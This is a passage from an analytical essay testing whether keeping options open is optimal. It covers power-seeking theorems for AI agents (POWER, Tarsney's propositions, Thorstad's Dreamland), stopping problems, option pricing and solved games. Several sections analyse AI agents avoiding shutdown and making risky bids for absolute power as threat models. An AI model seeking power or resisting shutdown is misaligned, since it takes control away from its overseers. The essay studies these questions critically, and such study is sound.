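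Delay can also change which state has more POWER. In another of their examples, one state leads to three endings after a one-step wait, while another leads to two endings at once. Under uniform rewards, the first has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4 and the second has 2/3, so the first has more POWER only when the discount rate γ is above 2/3. Counting endings would favour the first at every discount rate.

Tarsney's framework makes the opposite prediction for the town map. It has no discount rate and no rewards along the way, so a detour carries no penalty. The inn is more powerful by inclusion and, like the café that also serves cocoa, attracts 2/3 of agents, because those that want the harbour or the castle are indifferent and choose it half the time. If agents have even the slightest preference for reaching the better ending sooner, the share drops to 1/3. Real detours nearly always take time, fuel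 or attention, so a majority that consists largely of indifferent agents is weak support for a prediction.

### An extra option that changes nobody's route

Tarsney found a different kind of counterexample, which doesn't require a detour. An agent can go up or down. Going up gives it a fixed lottery over three outcomes, while going down lets it choose between two lotteries or any mixture of them.

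| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the "up" lottery into lottery A, so the lower branch contains a relabelled copy of everything on the upper branch, plus lottery B. Going down therefore gives strictly more power under Tarsney's relabelled version of inclusion.

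From one row of the table to the next, 1/6 of the probability moves from outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the probability of outcome 3 stays the same. If outcomes 1 and 2 have utilities u₁ and u₂, each row is worth (u₁ − u₂)/6 more than the row below it. An agent that prefers outcome 1 therefore ranks the lotteries in the order up, A, B and goes up. An agent that prefers outcome 2 ranks them in the order B, A, up and goes down. The observer has no reason to think either preference is more likely, so each branch has a probability of 1/2.

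Adding lottery B doesn't change which branch any agent chooses. Every agent that goes down to get B would have gone down for A alone, and no agent that prefers outcome 1 would go down for B. This is why Tarsney's Proposition 3 guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful branch, not that it is more likely to.

If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the upper branch and lottery A alone are each worth 1/2 on average. Adding lottery B raises the average value of the lower branch by 1/36, because an agent that prefers outcome 2 gains (u₂ − u₁)/6 by switching from A to B. As in the inn example, the extra option increases average value without making its branch the more common choice. Here the two branches tie, whereas in the inn example a majority chose the other branch.

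Tarsney recovers a strict majority under a stronger condition. If a relabelled copy of the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger set, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set (Proposition 4). The example doesn't meet this condition, because its lotteries all lie on a single line and none of them changes the chance of outcome 3. An agent that cares mostly about outcome 3 therefore gains very little from going down, even though the lower branch offers more lotteries.

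So counting options can fail to predict which action is more likely to be chosen when the new options are all of one kind. A shop that adds a tenth shade of blue paint offers more choice, but it won't attract people who want red, and people who want blue may have come anyway.

### Goals that call for different kinds of power

Tarsney considers one candidate for a better measure of power. It takes the highest probability the agent could give each event, meaning each set of outcomes, and averages these probabilities over all events. The measure gives every position a number, so it can rank any two positions. The question is whether a random agent would always tend to choose the position with the higher number.

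His Proposition 5 shows that no ranking of all positions can pass this test under his minimal assumptions about random goals. The proof uses two positions. With three outcomes they work as follows:

- In the protective position, the agent can rule out any one outcome. The other two then have a probability of 1/2 each.
- In the promoting position, the agent can raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5. The other two then have 1/5 each.

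The proposed measure ranks the protective position (0.69) above the promoting one (0.65), but not all agents prefer it. An "easy to please" agent assigns a utility of 1 to two outcomes and 0 to the third. It prefers the protective position, where it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, compared with 4/5 in the promoting position. A "hard to please" agent assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the others. It prefers the promoting position, where its expected utility is 3/5, compared with 1/2 in the protective position.

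An observer who is nearly certain that the agent is easy to please, but has no idea which outcome it dislikes, still treats all outcomes alike. So does an observer who is nearly certain that the agent is hard to please. The two observers make opposite predictions, each with a probability close to 100%, so any ranking that covers both positions will mislead one of them. The same construction works for any larger number of outcomes.

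How an agent's preferences vary across outcomes can matter in other ways too. Tarsney describes agents that regard about half of all outcomes as good and the rest as bad. They mainly want the power to reach a good outcome, and care little about getting the very best one. Agents that regard nearly all outcomes as equally good, apart from a few extremes, want control over those extremes. An observer can therefore learn more from how an agent's preferences vary than from a finer count of its options, even without knowing which outcomes the agent favours.

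The difficulty shrinks as power approaches the absolute. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can protect itself against the worst and secure the best, so both kinds of agent rank this position highest. Absolute power may be unattainable, but Tarsney notes that a position's expected utility changes continuously with the lotteries it offers, and so does the chance that a random agent will choose it. A position that lets an agent bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is therefore nearly as attractive as absolute power. So he expects convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of reaching such a position.

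His argument has two exceptions: agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, and agents for whom seeking power has serious drawbacks. For example, suppose an attempt to gain absolute power gives an agent its best outcome (utility 1) with probability q and otherwise its worst (utility 0). An agent whose present prospects have an expected utility of v will make the attempt only if q is greater than v. A hard-to-please agent with v = 0.1 will therefore try at any chance of success above 10%, while an easy-to-please agent with v = 0.95 needs a chance above 95%.

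Nearly every goal favours absolute power when gaining it requires no risk or sacrifice, but the share of agents that would make a risky bid for it depends on the distribution of v. Tarsney does not calculate this share, though he says that calculation would be the most interesting one, because the real challenge is to justify assumptions about an AI agent's goals and what it would have to risk or give up. He also points out that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, but his propositions don't establish how likely that is.

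### When the description of the world decides the count

Every count of options depends on which states someone chose to list. Turner and colleagues' 2019 version applies an early theorem to a textbook grid on which the agent can stay at any of eleven squares. For 10/11 of reward functions, a patient agent avoids one particular square. Turner and colleagues point out that extra terminal states elsewhere would bring the fraction closer to 1. By the same arithmetic, splitting the avoided square into ten squares with independent rewards would lower the fraction to 1/2. Redrawing the lake at the fork had the same effect on a smaller scale.

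The 2019 theorems assume that rewards have the same distribution at every state. Turner and colleagues wrote that without this assumption they could not prove much of interest, because a tailored distribution could make any part of a map attractive to most agents.

#### Unrolling the map into a tree

A more radical change of description removes the tendency altogether. If the state includes a log of every button the agent has pressed, no state can occur twice, because the log always grows. A map with loops and shared endings then becomes a tree. If the agent also has the same number of buttons everywhere, every point on the tree has the same number of branches, so the tree beyond any point has the same shape as the tree beyond any other. With an independent reward at every point, all states have the same POWER and every first move is equally likely to be optimal.

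This applies even to shutdown. If a machine has two buttons that do nothing after shutdown except add to the log, ten presses can still produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different logs, as many as when the machine is running. Shutdown therefore has as many futures on the tree as continued operation, although it was a single ending on the original map.

The agent's real abilities have not changed. Any goal that did not depend on the log before can still be defined without it, and will lead to the same behaviour. But such goals are a vanishingly small fraction of all the goals we can define on the tree, so a uniform draw almost never selects one.

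A defender of the theorems can accept this calculation but object to drawing goals at random from all possible rewards over logs. If a goal can reward any log, it is easy to write one that favours any given behaviour, for example by giving a reward of 1 if the log begins with a chosen sequence of presses and 0 otherwise. It isn't surprising that a random draw from such goals favours no action. The goals that people give to agents have more structure, and if most goals about places favour staying switched on, they still do so after we rewrite them for the tree. The log is also odd because it keeps recording a machine's choices after the machine has lost all influence over the world. A robot can affect what a security camera in its room records, but not after the robot has been destroyed.

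The critic can reply that a log may be a tiny part of a vast world, and that it would be strange if such a small addition changed what is true of most goals. Many worlds also contain a log implicitly. If a world's laws let us work out every earlier state from the present one, and different actions always have different effects, then the present state already determines every past action. As for structure, an observer could give more weight to goals with short descriptions. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of n presses on two buttons takes about n bits, so most goals that depend on a long log would get very little weight. But some simple goals also depend on the log, such as pressing the left button every time, so this weighting wouldn't necessarily restore the original majority.

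Both sides therefore need something other than a uniform draw over the most detailed description. The environment's structure produces a majority only when combined with an assumption about which differences between states are likely to matter to an agent's goals. The theorems cannot show that this assumption is true, but they yield a prediction if an observer can defend it for a given kind of agent.

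Tarsney raises the related possibility that an agent might care about its own conduct as well as the final outcome, and could be averse to seeking power. An arbitrarily strong aversion could outweigh any gain, so no goal would be convergent in the strongest sense, where a random agent pursues it with probability 1. He suggests that a bare majority of random agents might still seek power, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction. Gallow's result for one-off choices between two actions suggests otherwise.

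#### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the dependence on description to challenge the result about shutdown. He takes Turner and colleagues' map with a dead end and two nearly identical sides, and replaces the dead end with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a step-by-step copy of the plans available on either side of the map. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that, for most goals, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going left or right.

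Dreamland doesn't need to be very large. For a patient agent with independent uniform rewards, the original dead end is optimal with probability 24%. The probability rises to 49% if Dreamland has three states and the agent can stay in any of them, and to 76% if it has ten.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If we accept the prediction, the danger isn't what he calls durable, because designers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland, where an agent that resists being switched off would choose to count sheep forever.

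One could reply instead that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. If every state in Dreamland always has the same reward as the others, the agent gains nothing from having ten of them, and the probability falls from 76% back to 24%. But he argues that anyone who accepts this reply gives up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive in the first place. If a large network can be worth no more than a single state, we can infer little about how agents will treat shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

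The dilemma defeats an argument that only counts outcomes, but not one that considers how those outcomes differ. Most people would expect the world outside Dreamland to vary in ways that matter to many goals, because factories, forests and hospitals differ from one another more than one count of sheep differs from the next. If so, the rewards outside are closer to independent draws than the rewards inside, and most goals still favour staying out. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what agents are likely to value, and the same reasoning has to apply to other examples. Thousands of final screens in Pac-Man may differ only in the position of a dot, and an agent that doesn't care about dots has far fewer distinct endings to choose from than there are screens.

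### Options that an agent cannot find

An agent can also fail to choose a powerful state because it doesn't know how to use it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the ranking of an easy state and a hard state can change as the agent learns. Half of the agent's actions at the start lead to the easy state, which has two possible endings. The other half lead to the hard state, which has three, but two of those each require one rare action. The number of available actions is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

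Turner and colleagues measure what a bounded agent can achieve by replacing the optimal policy in the definition of POWER with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. They work through three stages of learning. The results below are from the start, with independent uniform rewards and a patient agent.

| What the agent knows | Value of the start to the agent | Chance that it goes to the hard state |
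|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| The whole map | 5/6 | 3/5 |

At the middle stage the agent can choose among three endings, two of which are beyond the easy state, so it usually goes to the easy state. Once it knows the rare actions, it can choose among five endings, three of which are beyond the hard state. An observer who calculated ordinary POWER would have predicted a tendency towards the hard state all along. That prediction is wrong at the middle stage, when the agent knows most of the map, and becomes correct once the agent knows all of it.

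Better knowledge raises the value of the start at every stage, although the map never changes. Turner and colleagues infer that bounded agents can gain power in two ways, by improving the policies they know and by moving to states that suit those policies. Moving may take an agent away from the state with the most options in principle. How long it stays away depends on how hard those options are to find. If the hard state had ten buttons, an agent would find both rare endings within a few minutes, but with the number of actions in the example, no feasible amount of random search would find either.

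## Stopping problems: the exact point at which an option should be given up

An agent that knows its goal, and knows exactly what each of its options is worth, needs only the best one. If the best is worth m, adding another option worth x raises what the agent can get by

max(0, x − m).

For an agent with a known goal, extra options have value only if something may still change its choice, such as new information about the world or a shift in its own preferences. For example, a diner who likes the soup best loses nothing when the kitchen runs out of everything else.

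Suppose an agent has an offer worth 0.6. A second offer is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, so it averages 0.5, less than the first. If the agent must choose now, the second offer adds nothing. If it can learn the second offer's value before choosing, it will switch half the time and gain 0.3 when it does, so the second offer adds 0.15 on average.

Penalties and delays reduce this value. The agent should keep the second offer open only if the penalty for doing so is at most 0.15. If waiting carries no penalty but postpones the reward by one step, the agent expects 0.75 later instead of 0.6 now, so it should wait only if its discount factor γ is above 0.8.

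A stopping problem is to work out when an agent should end a wait of this kind. Many of these problems have exact solutions, which show where claim A, that keeping more options open is optimal for a given goal, stops being true.

### When to stop searching

*Applications*, a chapter on stopping rules from UCLA, solves the problem of selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the seller pays a cost c for each. If the seller can also go back to earlier offers, continuing the search keeps them all open and adds a new one, while accepting an offer ends the search. The seller loses nothing by continuing except c, so a seller who follows the option-keeping heuristic will always wait for another offer.

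Let m be the best offer so far. The next offer is higher with probability 1 − m, and when it is higher, it beats m by (1 − m)/2 on average. The expected gain from another draw is therefore (1 − m)²/2. The seller should continue while this exceeds c, and stop as soon as

m ≥ 1 − √(2c).

The searcher only needs to look one draw ahead, because the best offer so far never falls. If another draw isn't worth its cost now, it won't be worth it later either.

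| Cost per draw | Lowest offer to accept | Average number of draws | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

If each draw costs 0.02, a seller should continue when the best offer is 0.79 and accept when it is 0.81. One needless draw this close to the threshold loses little, about 0.002 on average at 0.81. But a seller who follows the heuristic for 50 draws spends 1.00 to get a best offer that averages 0.98.

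If draws are free, the threshold rises to 1. Any offer below 1 leaves some chance of a better one, so the seller never sells the house.

The right to return to earlier offers is worth nothing here. Under the best policy, a seller turns down 0.6 because it is below 0.8, then continues until an offer reaches 0.8, and so never goes back to an earlier offer. As UCLA notes, the same rule is optimal for a seller who loses each offer by declining it. A seller should therefore refuse to pay even a small fee for this right, although it keeps every past offer open.

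A deadline makes the right to return to an earlier offer valuable. If the seller can get at most two offers, at a cost of 0.02 each, this right raises the average result from 0.595 to 0.629. The seller can take the first offer if the second is disappointing, so the right is worth up to 0.034.

Delay sets a threshold, just as a cost per draw does. If draws are free but each one postpones the sale by a step, the seller should accept any offer of at least (1 − √(1 − γ²))/γ, which is 0.87 at γ = 0.99 and 0.63 at γ = 0.9. More patient sellers hold out for more, but for any γ below 1, some offers are good enough to end the search.

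### When to exercise a financial option

In finance, an option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) something at a fixed price, the strike. *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973) distinguishes American options, which the holder can exercise at any time up to the expiry date, from European ones, which the holder can exercise only on a specified date. Exercising an American option early gives up the chance to decide later, so a holder who follows the option-keeping heuristic waits until expiry.

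Keeping a call option open is always right when the share pays no dividends. Black and Scholes report Robert Merton's proof that such a call is worth more than the holder would get by exercising it immediately.

Exercising a call with a strike of 100 and a year to run gains 50 if the share is priced at 150. With interest at 5%, the holder could instead keep the call and put 95.24 in the bank, which grows to 100 by the expiry date. The holder then uses the money to buy the share if it is above 100, and otherwise keeps the money. Either way, the holder ends up with at least the value of a share, so the call and the 95.24 must together be worth at least 150 today. The call is therefore worth at least 54.76. UCLA's *American Options*, a lecture for a mathematics course, proves the general case by the same comparison.

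The holder of the call loses nothing by waiting. The share pays no dividends to miss, the money set aside for the strike price earns interest in the meantime, and the holder can still decline to buy if the price collapses.

A put, by contrast, can be worth exercising early. Suppose the strike is 100, the share price has fallen to 1 and interest is again 5%. Exercising now pays 99. Waiting a year pays at most 100, if the share becomes worthless, and that is worth only about 95 today. Even if the share were certain to become worthless, waiting more than about eleven weeks would lose more in interest than the extra 1 gained.

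Black (1977), in *The Search for Put Option Values*, attributes early exercise of a put to this lost interest. He writes that if interest rates are zero and the share pays no dividends, exercising a put or a call early almost never pays. A large dividend can make it worth exercising a call just before the payment, because only shareholders receive it. The same dividend gives the holder of a put a reason to wait, because the share price drops once the company has paid it.

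A put has a boundary price at each date before expiry. The holder should keep the put while the share price is above the boundary and exercise it when the price falls to the boundary. Black found no simple formula for the value of an American put. One method he describes is to build a table with a row for each share price and a column for each date, filled in backwards from the known values at expiry. The holder can then decide whether to give up the option by comparing what exercise pays now with what the put is worth if held.

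### Waiting to learn about the world

Economists have made a strong case for keeping options open when a decision is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, developed the idea of quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

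Suppose a government can build a dam worth 100 in a wild valley. Leaving the valley wild is equally likely to be worth 20 or 160, an average of 90, so if the government had to decide now, it should build. But suppose a year of research would reveal the valley's value, and postponing the decision costs 12 whatever the result. The government could then build if the wild valley is worth 20 and preserve it if it is worth 160. This gives an average of 130, or 118 after the cost of waiting, so it is better to wait.

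If the government waited but learned nothing, it would build a year later and end up with 88. The quasi-option value is therefore 118 minus 88, or 30. The government need not dislike risk for this to hold, but the dam must be permanent. If the government could remove it and restore the valley for free, it could build now and correct any mistake later.

A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting. If waiting cost 35 instead of 12, the quasi-option value would still be 30, but the government would average 95 by waiting and 100 by building at once. It should build at once if waiting costs more than 30.

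Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck measure option value differently in their work on business investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning if the agent preserves the option, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of preserving it when the agent can learn. With a waiting cost of 12, this net value is 118 − 100 = 18.

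Spending money can be as irreversible as losing a valley. The OECD gives the example of investment in fishing fleets, where the equipment has only one use. A town considering a sea wall may therefore face an irreversible loss whether or not it builds, since it can't recover the money spent on the wall or undo a flood. The town can't use a rule against irreversible steps to decide until someone estimates how likely each loss is and how much it matters.

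### Not knowing what one will want

An agent can also be unsure of its own future tastes. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies an agent that picks a menu now and an item from it later. An agent with a preference for flexibility finds every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

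Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, presents Kreps's formula for the value of a menu A as a sum over the tastes s that the agent might turn out to have:

V(A) = Σ p(s) × (the highest uₛ(x) among the items x in A).

p(s) is the weight on taste s, and uₛ(x) is how much the agent would like item x if it had that taste. The table applies this to a guest who must order now for a dinner next week and is equally likely to be in either of two moods.

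| Menu | Value in mood 1 | Value in mood 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Steak | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Chicken | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fish and steak | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| All three | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The guest should pay up to 2 to have both fish and steak available instead of ordering chicken. Chicken is the best dish if the guest can order only one, but it adds nothing to a menu that already has the other two, because it isn't the guest's favourite in either mood. So the value of adding an option depends on what else is available.

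If the guest already knows which mood to expect, a menu with both dishes is worth no more than a menu with only the favourite. An agent whose tastes are fixed and known therefore gains nothing from keeping options open for this reason, although it may still have reason to wait for news about the world.

Kreps's condition also implies that a larger menu is never worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends his analysis to agents that sometimes prefer commitment. A dieter who expects to give in to cake may prefer a menu with only salad to one with both. The extra option then has negative value, which max(0, x − m) can never produce because it assumes that the later choice will serve the agent's present goal.

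### Paying to keep doors open

People sometimes keep options they should drop according to these calculations. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) tested this using a computer game with three rooms, each behind its own door. Players had a fixed number of clicks. Each click inside a room paid a random amount of money, while switching rooms used up a click and paid nothing. For some players, all the doors stayed open. For others, a door shrank with every click spent elsewhere and disappeared for good after 15 such clicks, unless the player clicked on it to restore it to full size.

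In the first experiment, 157 players had 100 clicks each, and every room paid 3¢ per click on average. The most profitable strategy was to choose any room and stay there. When the doors were permanent, players switched rooms 7.5 times on average and earned 8% less than they would have by staying in one room. When doors could disappear, they switched 16.7 times and earned 14% less.

The players didn't know that the rooms paid the same on average, so some switching was a reasonable way to find out. A second experiment, with 105 people, therefore gave some of them a practice round and told others that the averages were equal. This reduced switching overall but didn't significantly change the effect of disappearing doors. Players whose doors could disappear also gave up their least favoured room later, after about 27 clicks instead of 10.

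Shin and Ariely then charged some players 3¢ for each switch, in addition to the lost click. Across the 86 people in this experiment, disappearing doors still raised the average number of switches from 5.4 to 13.3. Shin and Ariely say the fee doubled the cost of a switch, but they also report an average payoff of 10¢ per click, which would make the increase only about 30%. The result is therefore weaker evidence that people ignore the cost of keeping options open.

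The last experiment, with 91 people, separated a desire for flexibility from a dislike of losing things. The rooms now paid 2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢ on average, and some players could bring back a vanished door for free, so letting one disappear did not reduce their flexibility. These players still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 for players whose doors never disappeared and 12.8 for players whose doors could disappear for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that an aversion to loss explains the behaviour better than a desire for flexibility.

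Later experiments show that people do give up options when the differences in payoff are clear. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. Among players whose doors could disappear, those with nine equally good rooms tended to keep four to six doors to the end. Those whose rooms paid an average of 1, 3 or 5 points per click tended to keep only one to three.

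Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argue that keeping doors open can be a sensible habit that happens to work badly in the original game. Food patches often run out as animals feed from them, so alternatives are worth maintaining. They told 63 students that payoffs fell with use in one imaginary casino, rose in another, and stayed the same in a third. The students switched most where they expected payoffs to fall, although payoffs did not actually fall with use in any of the casinos.

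In the casino with stable payoffs, the threat of losing rooms raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The rooms averaged 50, 55 and 60 points per play, and switching used up a click, so a player who knew the averages would move from the middle room to the best one only with more than 12 clicks left. Across the three casinos, students facing the threat earned about as much per play as the others. Their extra switches therefore didn't lead them to better rooms, and each one lost them a play worth about 55 points.

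## Solved games: perfect moves compared with the moves that keep most options

In a stopping problem, an agent gives up an option when keeping it open would take too much money or time. A game adds an opponent, who can remove a player's options or exploit them. Solved games are a harder test of claim A, that the action leaving more options open is optimal for a given goal. Each player has one fixed goal, and the other player works against it.

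A perfect move preserves the best result that a player can force. If a player can force a win, a move that lets the opponent draw is a mistake. When a solution covers every position, anyone can list the legal moves, count the options each one leaves, and check which are perfect. The counts below for Nim, tic-tac-toe and single positions in chess and Othello are calculated directly from the rules, not taken from published studies of option-keeping.

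In a game with an opponent, we also have to decide whose options to count. After a player moves, it is the opponent's turn, so the legal moves in the new position are the opponent's. We can measure the player's own mobility by counting the moves it would have if it could move again immediately. In some games, this count always equals the opponent's number of legal moves.

### Nim, where both players draw on the same moves

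In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A heap of five allows five moves (taking one, two, three, four or five counters), so the number of legal moves always equals the total number of counters left. Taking a single counter therefore leaves the most options.

Suppose the heaps contain 5 and 1. The player to move has six choices.

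| Heaps after the move | Legal moves left | Result with perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Loss |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | Loss |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | Loss |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | Loss |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | Win |
| 1 | 1 | Loss |

In Nim with heaps of 5 and 1, where taking the last counter wins, the only winning move is to take four counters from the larger heap. This leaves two heaps of 1, so the opponent must take one and the player takes the other. Two moves keep five options open, and both lose to a good reply. If the player takes the heap of 1, the opponent takes the whole heap of 5. If the player takes one counter from the heap of 5, the opponent reduces the remaining 4 and 1 to 1 and 1. Leaving as few options as possible, by taking the whole heap of 5, also loses because the opponent takes the last counter.

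The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete theory of Nim in 1901. He wrote each heap's size as a sum of different powers of two, so that 5 is 4 + 1 and 3 is 2 + 1. A position is balanced if every power appears an even number of times across the heaps. Any move from a balanced position upsets the balance, because it changes the powers in only one heap. From an unbalanced position, a player can always restore the balance in one move. The empty table is balanced, so a player who leaves a balanced position every time will take the last counter.

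In Nim with heaps of 5, 3 and 1, the heaps split into powers of two as 4 + 1, 2 + 1 and 1. Only the heap of 5 contains a 4, so the player has to take from that heap, and only reducing it to 2 leaves an even number of each power. This winning move leaves heaps of 2, 3 and 1, with six legal moves. Taking a single counter from any heap would leave eight legal moves but lose against perfect play.

If the goal is reversed, so that whoever takes the last counter loses, the only winning move from 5, 3 and 1 is still to reduce the 5 to 2. The two versions of the game have the same winning moves as long as at least two heaps contain two or more counters, but they differ when only one such heap is left. For example, if the opponent replies by removing the heap of 2, leaving 3 and 1, a player who wants the last counter should reduce the 3 to 1, while a player who wants to avoid it should take the whole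 heap of 3.

So players with opposite goals should make the same move, much as instrumental convergence predicts, but it isn't the move that keeps the most options open. Both players need to control the balance of the heaps, and the number of counters is a poor guide to that.

Two goals are too few to provide much evidence about claim B, that keeping options open is optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't settle it either, because they vary the goal while holding the environment fixed. In Nim, changing the goal also changes the player's environment, which includes an opponent whose best replies depend on the version being played.

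### Games in which running out of moves means losing

In Nim, when taking the last counter wins, a player who faces an empty table has no legal move and loses. Keeping the most moves available fails as a heuristic even in this game, because every move that a player preserves is also available to the opponent.

In Collapsi, a card game that Mark Ball released in 2025, the players have partly separate options. Sixteen cards form a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges connect, and each player has a pawn. A pawn must move exactly as many spaces as the number on the card it is leaving, and that card is then out of play for the rest of the game. The first player who cannot move loses. Because the pawns stand on different cards, one player can have several moves while the other has none.

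Young (2026), in *Collapsi is strongly solved*, calculated the result of perfect play for every possible deal. The first player can force a win in 77.7% of deals and the second player in the rest. Neither player can ever force a win in fewer than seven turns, counting both players' turns, and no game can last more than 14.

An earlier version of the rules gave both players more choice on a pawn's first turn. The pawn could move one, two, three or four spaces, which let it reach any card still in play, whereas now it moves one. Under the old rules the first player wins only 37.5% of deals. Young doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that the second player chooses after seeing where the first pawn has gone.

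For an agent choosing alone, an extra option that it can ignore does no harm. But in Collapsi, giving both players the same extra freedom more than halves the first player's share of wins. An agent that gains options may end up worse off if its rivals gain them too and can use them better.

Young doesn't compare perfect moves with those that leave a pawn the most choices, and leaves the search for practical strategies to future work. The solver would make the comparison easy, since it finds a perfect move from any position in a fraction of a second. The losing condition doesn't settle the result, because a player needs only one legal move per turn to stay in the game. A position with one move now and a safe route afterwards is better than one with four moves that all lead to dead ends.

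### Tic-tac-toe, where the count cannot tell moves apart

Every move in tic-tac-toe fills one square, so after three moves there are six empty squares, wherever the marks are. On any given turn, every move that doesn't end the game therefore gets the same mobility score, whether it is good or bad.

The same thing happens in a one-heap version of Nim in which players take one, two or three counters per turn and whoever takes the last counter wins. From 21 counters, the only winning move is to take one and leave 20. The player then wins by leaving a multiple of four after every turn. But the opponent has three legal moves whether 20, 19 or 18 counters remain, so counting legal moves doesn't distinguish the winning move from the other two.

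One finer measure for tic-tac-toe is the number of lines of three that pass through a square. The centre is on four lines, a corner on three and the middle of an edge on two. This ranks the opening moves, but perfect play leads to a draw after any of them.

| Opening move | Lines through the square | Replies that hold the draw, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4 | 4 |
| Corner | 3 | 1 |
| Edge | 2 | 4 |

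The last column shows how careful the opponent has to be. After a corner opening, only the centre holds the draw, and the other seven replies lose. After a centre opening, only the four corners hold it. After an edge opening, the safe replies are the centre, the two nearest corners and the opposite edge. Perfect players draw from any opening, but the corner is the hardest opening for an opponent who may make mistakes to answer, even though it is on fewer lines than the centre.

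The heuristic of keeping the most options open does worst at the end of a tic-tac-toe game. Suppose it is X's turn, five squares are empty, and X has two marks in a line with the third square empty. Completing the line wins and leaves no further moves, while any other move leaves four. A player who always followed the heuristic would therefore pass up the win. If O also has two marks in a line with the third square empty, and X doesn't block it, O can win on the next turn.

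An obvious fix is to take a win whenever one is available and otherwise choose the move that keeps the most options. A player following this rule no longer passes up wins, but only because the rule uses the goal directly on the last move. On all earlier moves in tic-tac-toe, the option count is as uninformative as before.

### Chess endings

Nobody has solved chess as a whole, but endgame tablebases strongly solve endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A tablebase is a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with a certain set of pieces. The positions below all have seven pieces or fewer and are simple enough to check by hand. The board's columns are lettered a to h, and its rows are numbered 1 to 8.

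#### A player who would rather pass

White has a king on d6 and a pawn on c7, and Black's king is on c8. If it is Black's turn, the only legal move is king to b7. White then moves the king to d7, promotes the pawn to a queen on the next turn, and wins.

If it is White's turn, White has six legal moves, and none of them wins. Five leave the pawn undefended, and Black's king captures it. The sixth, moving the king to c6, protects the pawn but leaves Black with no legal move. Because Black is not in check, this is stalemate, which is a draw.

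Chess players call this a mutual zugzwang, a position in which each player would do better if the other had to move. White would win by passing, but the rules don't allow it, and all six of White's legal moves lead to a worse result.

Zugzwang is a real but narrow exception to the idea that having choices helps. Tarsney's argument that survival is useful assumes that an agent can decline to act, and agents outside games often can. Even in chess, zugzwang is uncommon. It occurs mainly in endings with few pieces and very rarely in the middle of a game, when a player nearly always has a harmless move available.

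#### An extra pawn that loses the game

A king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king, but they sometimes can if the defender also has a pawn. Suppose White has a king on f7 and knights on e7 and f6, and Black has only a king on h8, with Black to move. White covers every square the black king could move to, so the game is a draw by stalemate.

Adding a black pawn on d2 gives Black four legal moves, because the pawn can advance to d1 and become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Whichever Black chooses, White gives checkmate by moving the knight from e7 to g6. Without the pawn, Black has no legal moves and the game is a draw.

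#### A rook that is better than a queen

These examples compare positions, but claim A is about choosing an action. A well-known ending involves such a choice. White, to move, has a king on c2 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4.

Players nearly always promote a pawn to a queen, which can move like a rook and also diagonally. Promoting to a queen here only draws, even though it would give White 22 legal moves if White could move again immediately, including all 15 it would have with a rook.

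Black answers the queen by moving the rook to c4, which gives check and attacks the queen along the same column. If White's king steps aside, Black takes the queen and wins with the rook. If the queen takes the rook, it also covers a2, the last square open to the black king, and the result is stalemate.

Promoting to a rook avoids this. If Black tries the same check, White captures, and the black king can still move to a2, after which White's rook gives checkmate from a4. Black's best defence is to put its rook on a4 instead, but White's king then moves to b3, attacking that rook and threatening checkmate on c1, and Black cannot meet both threats.

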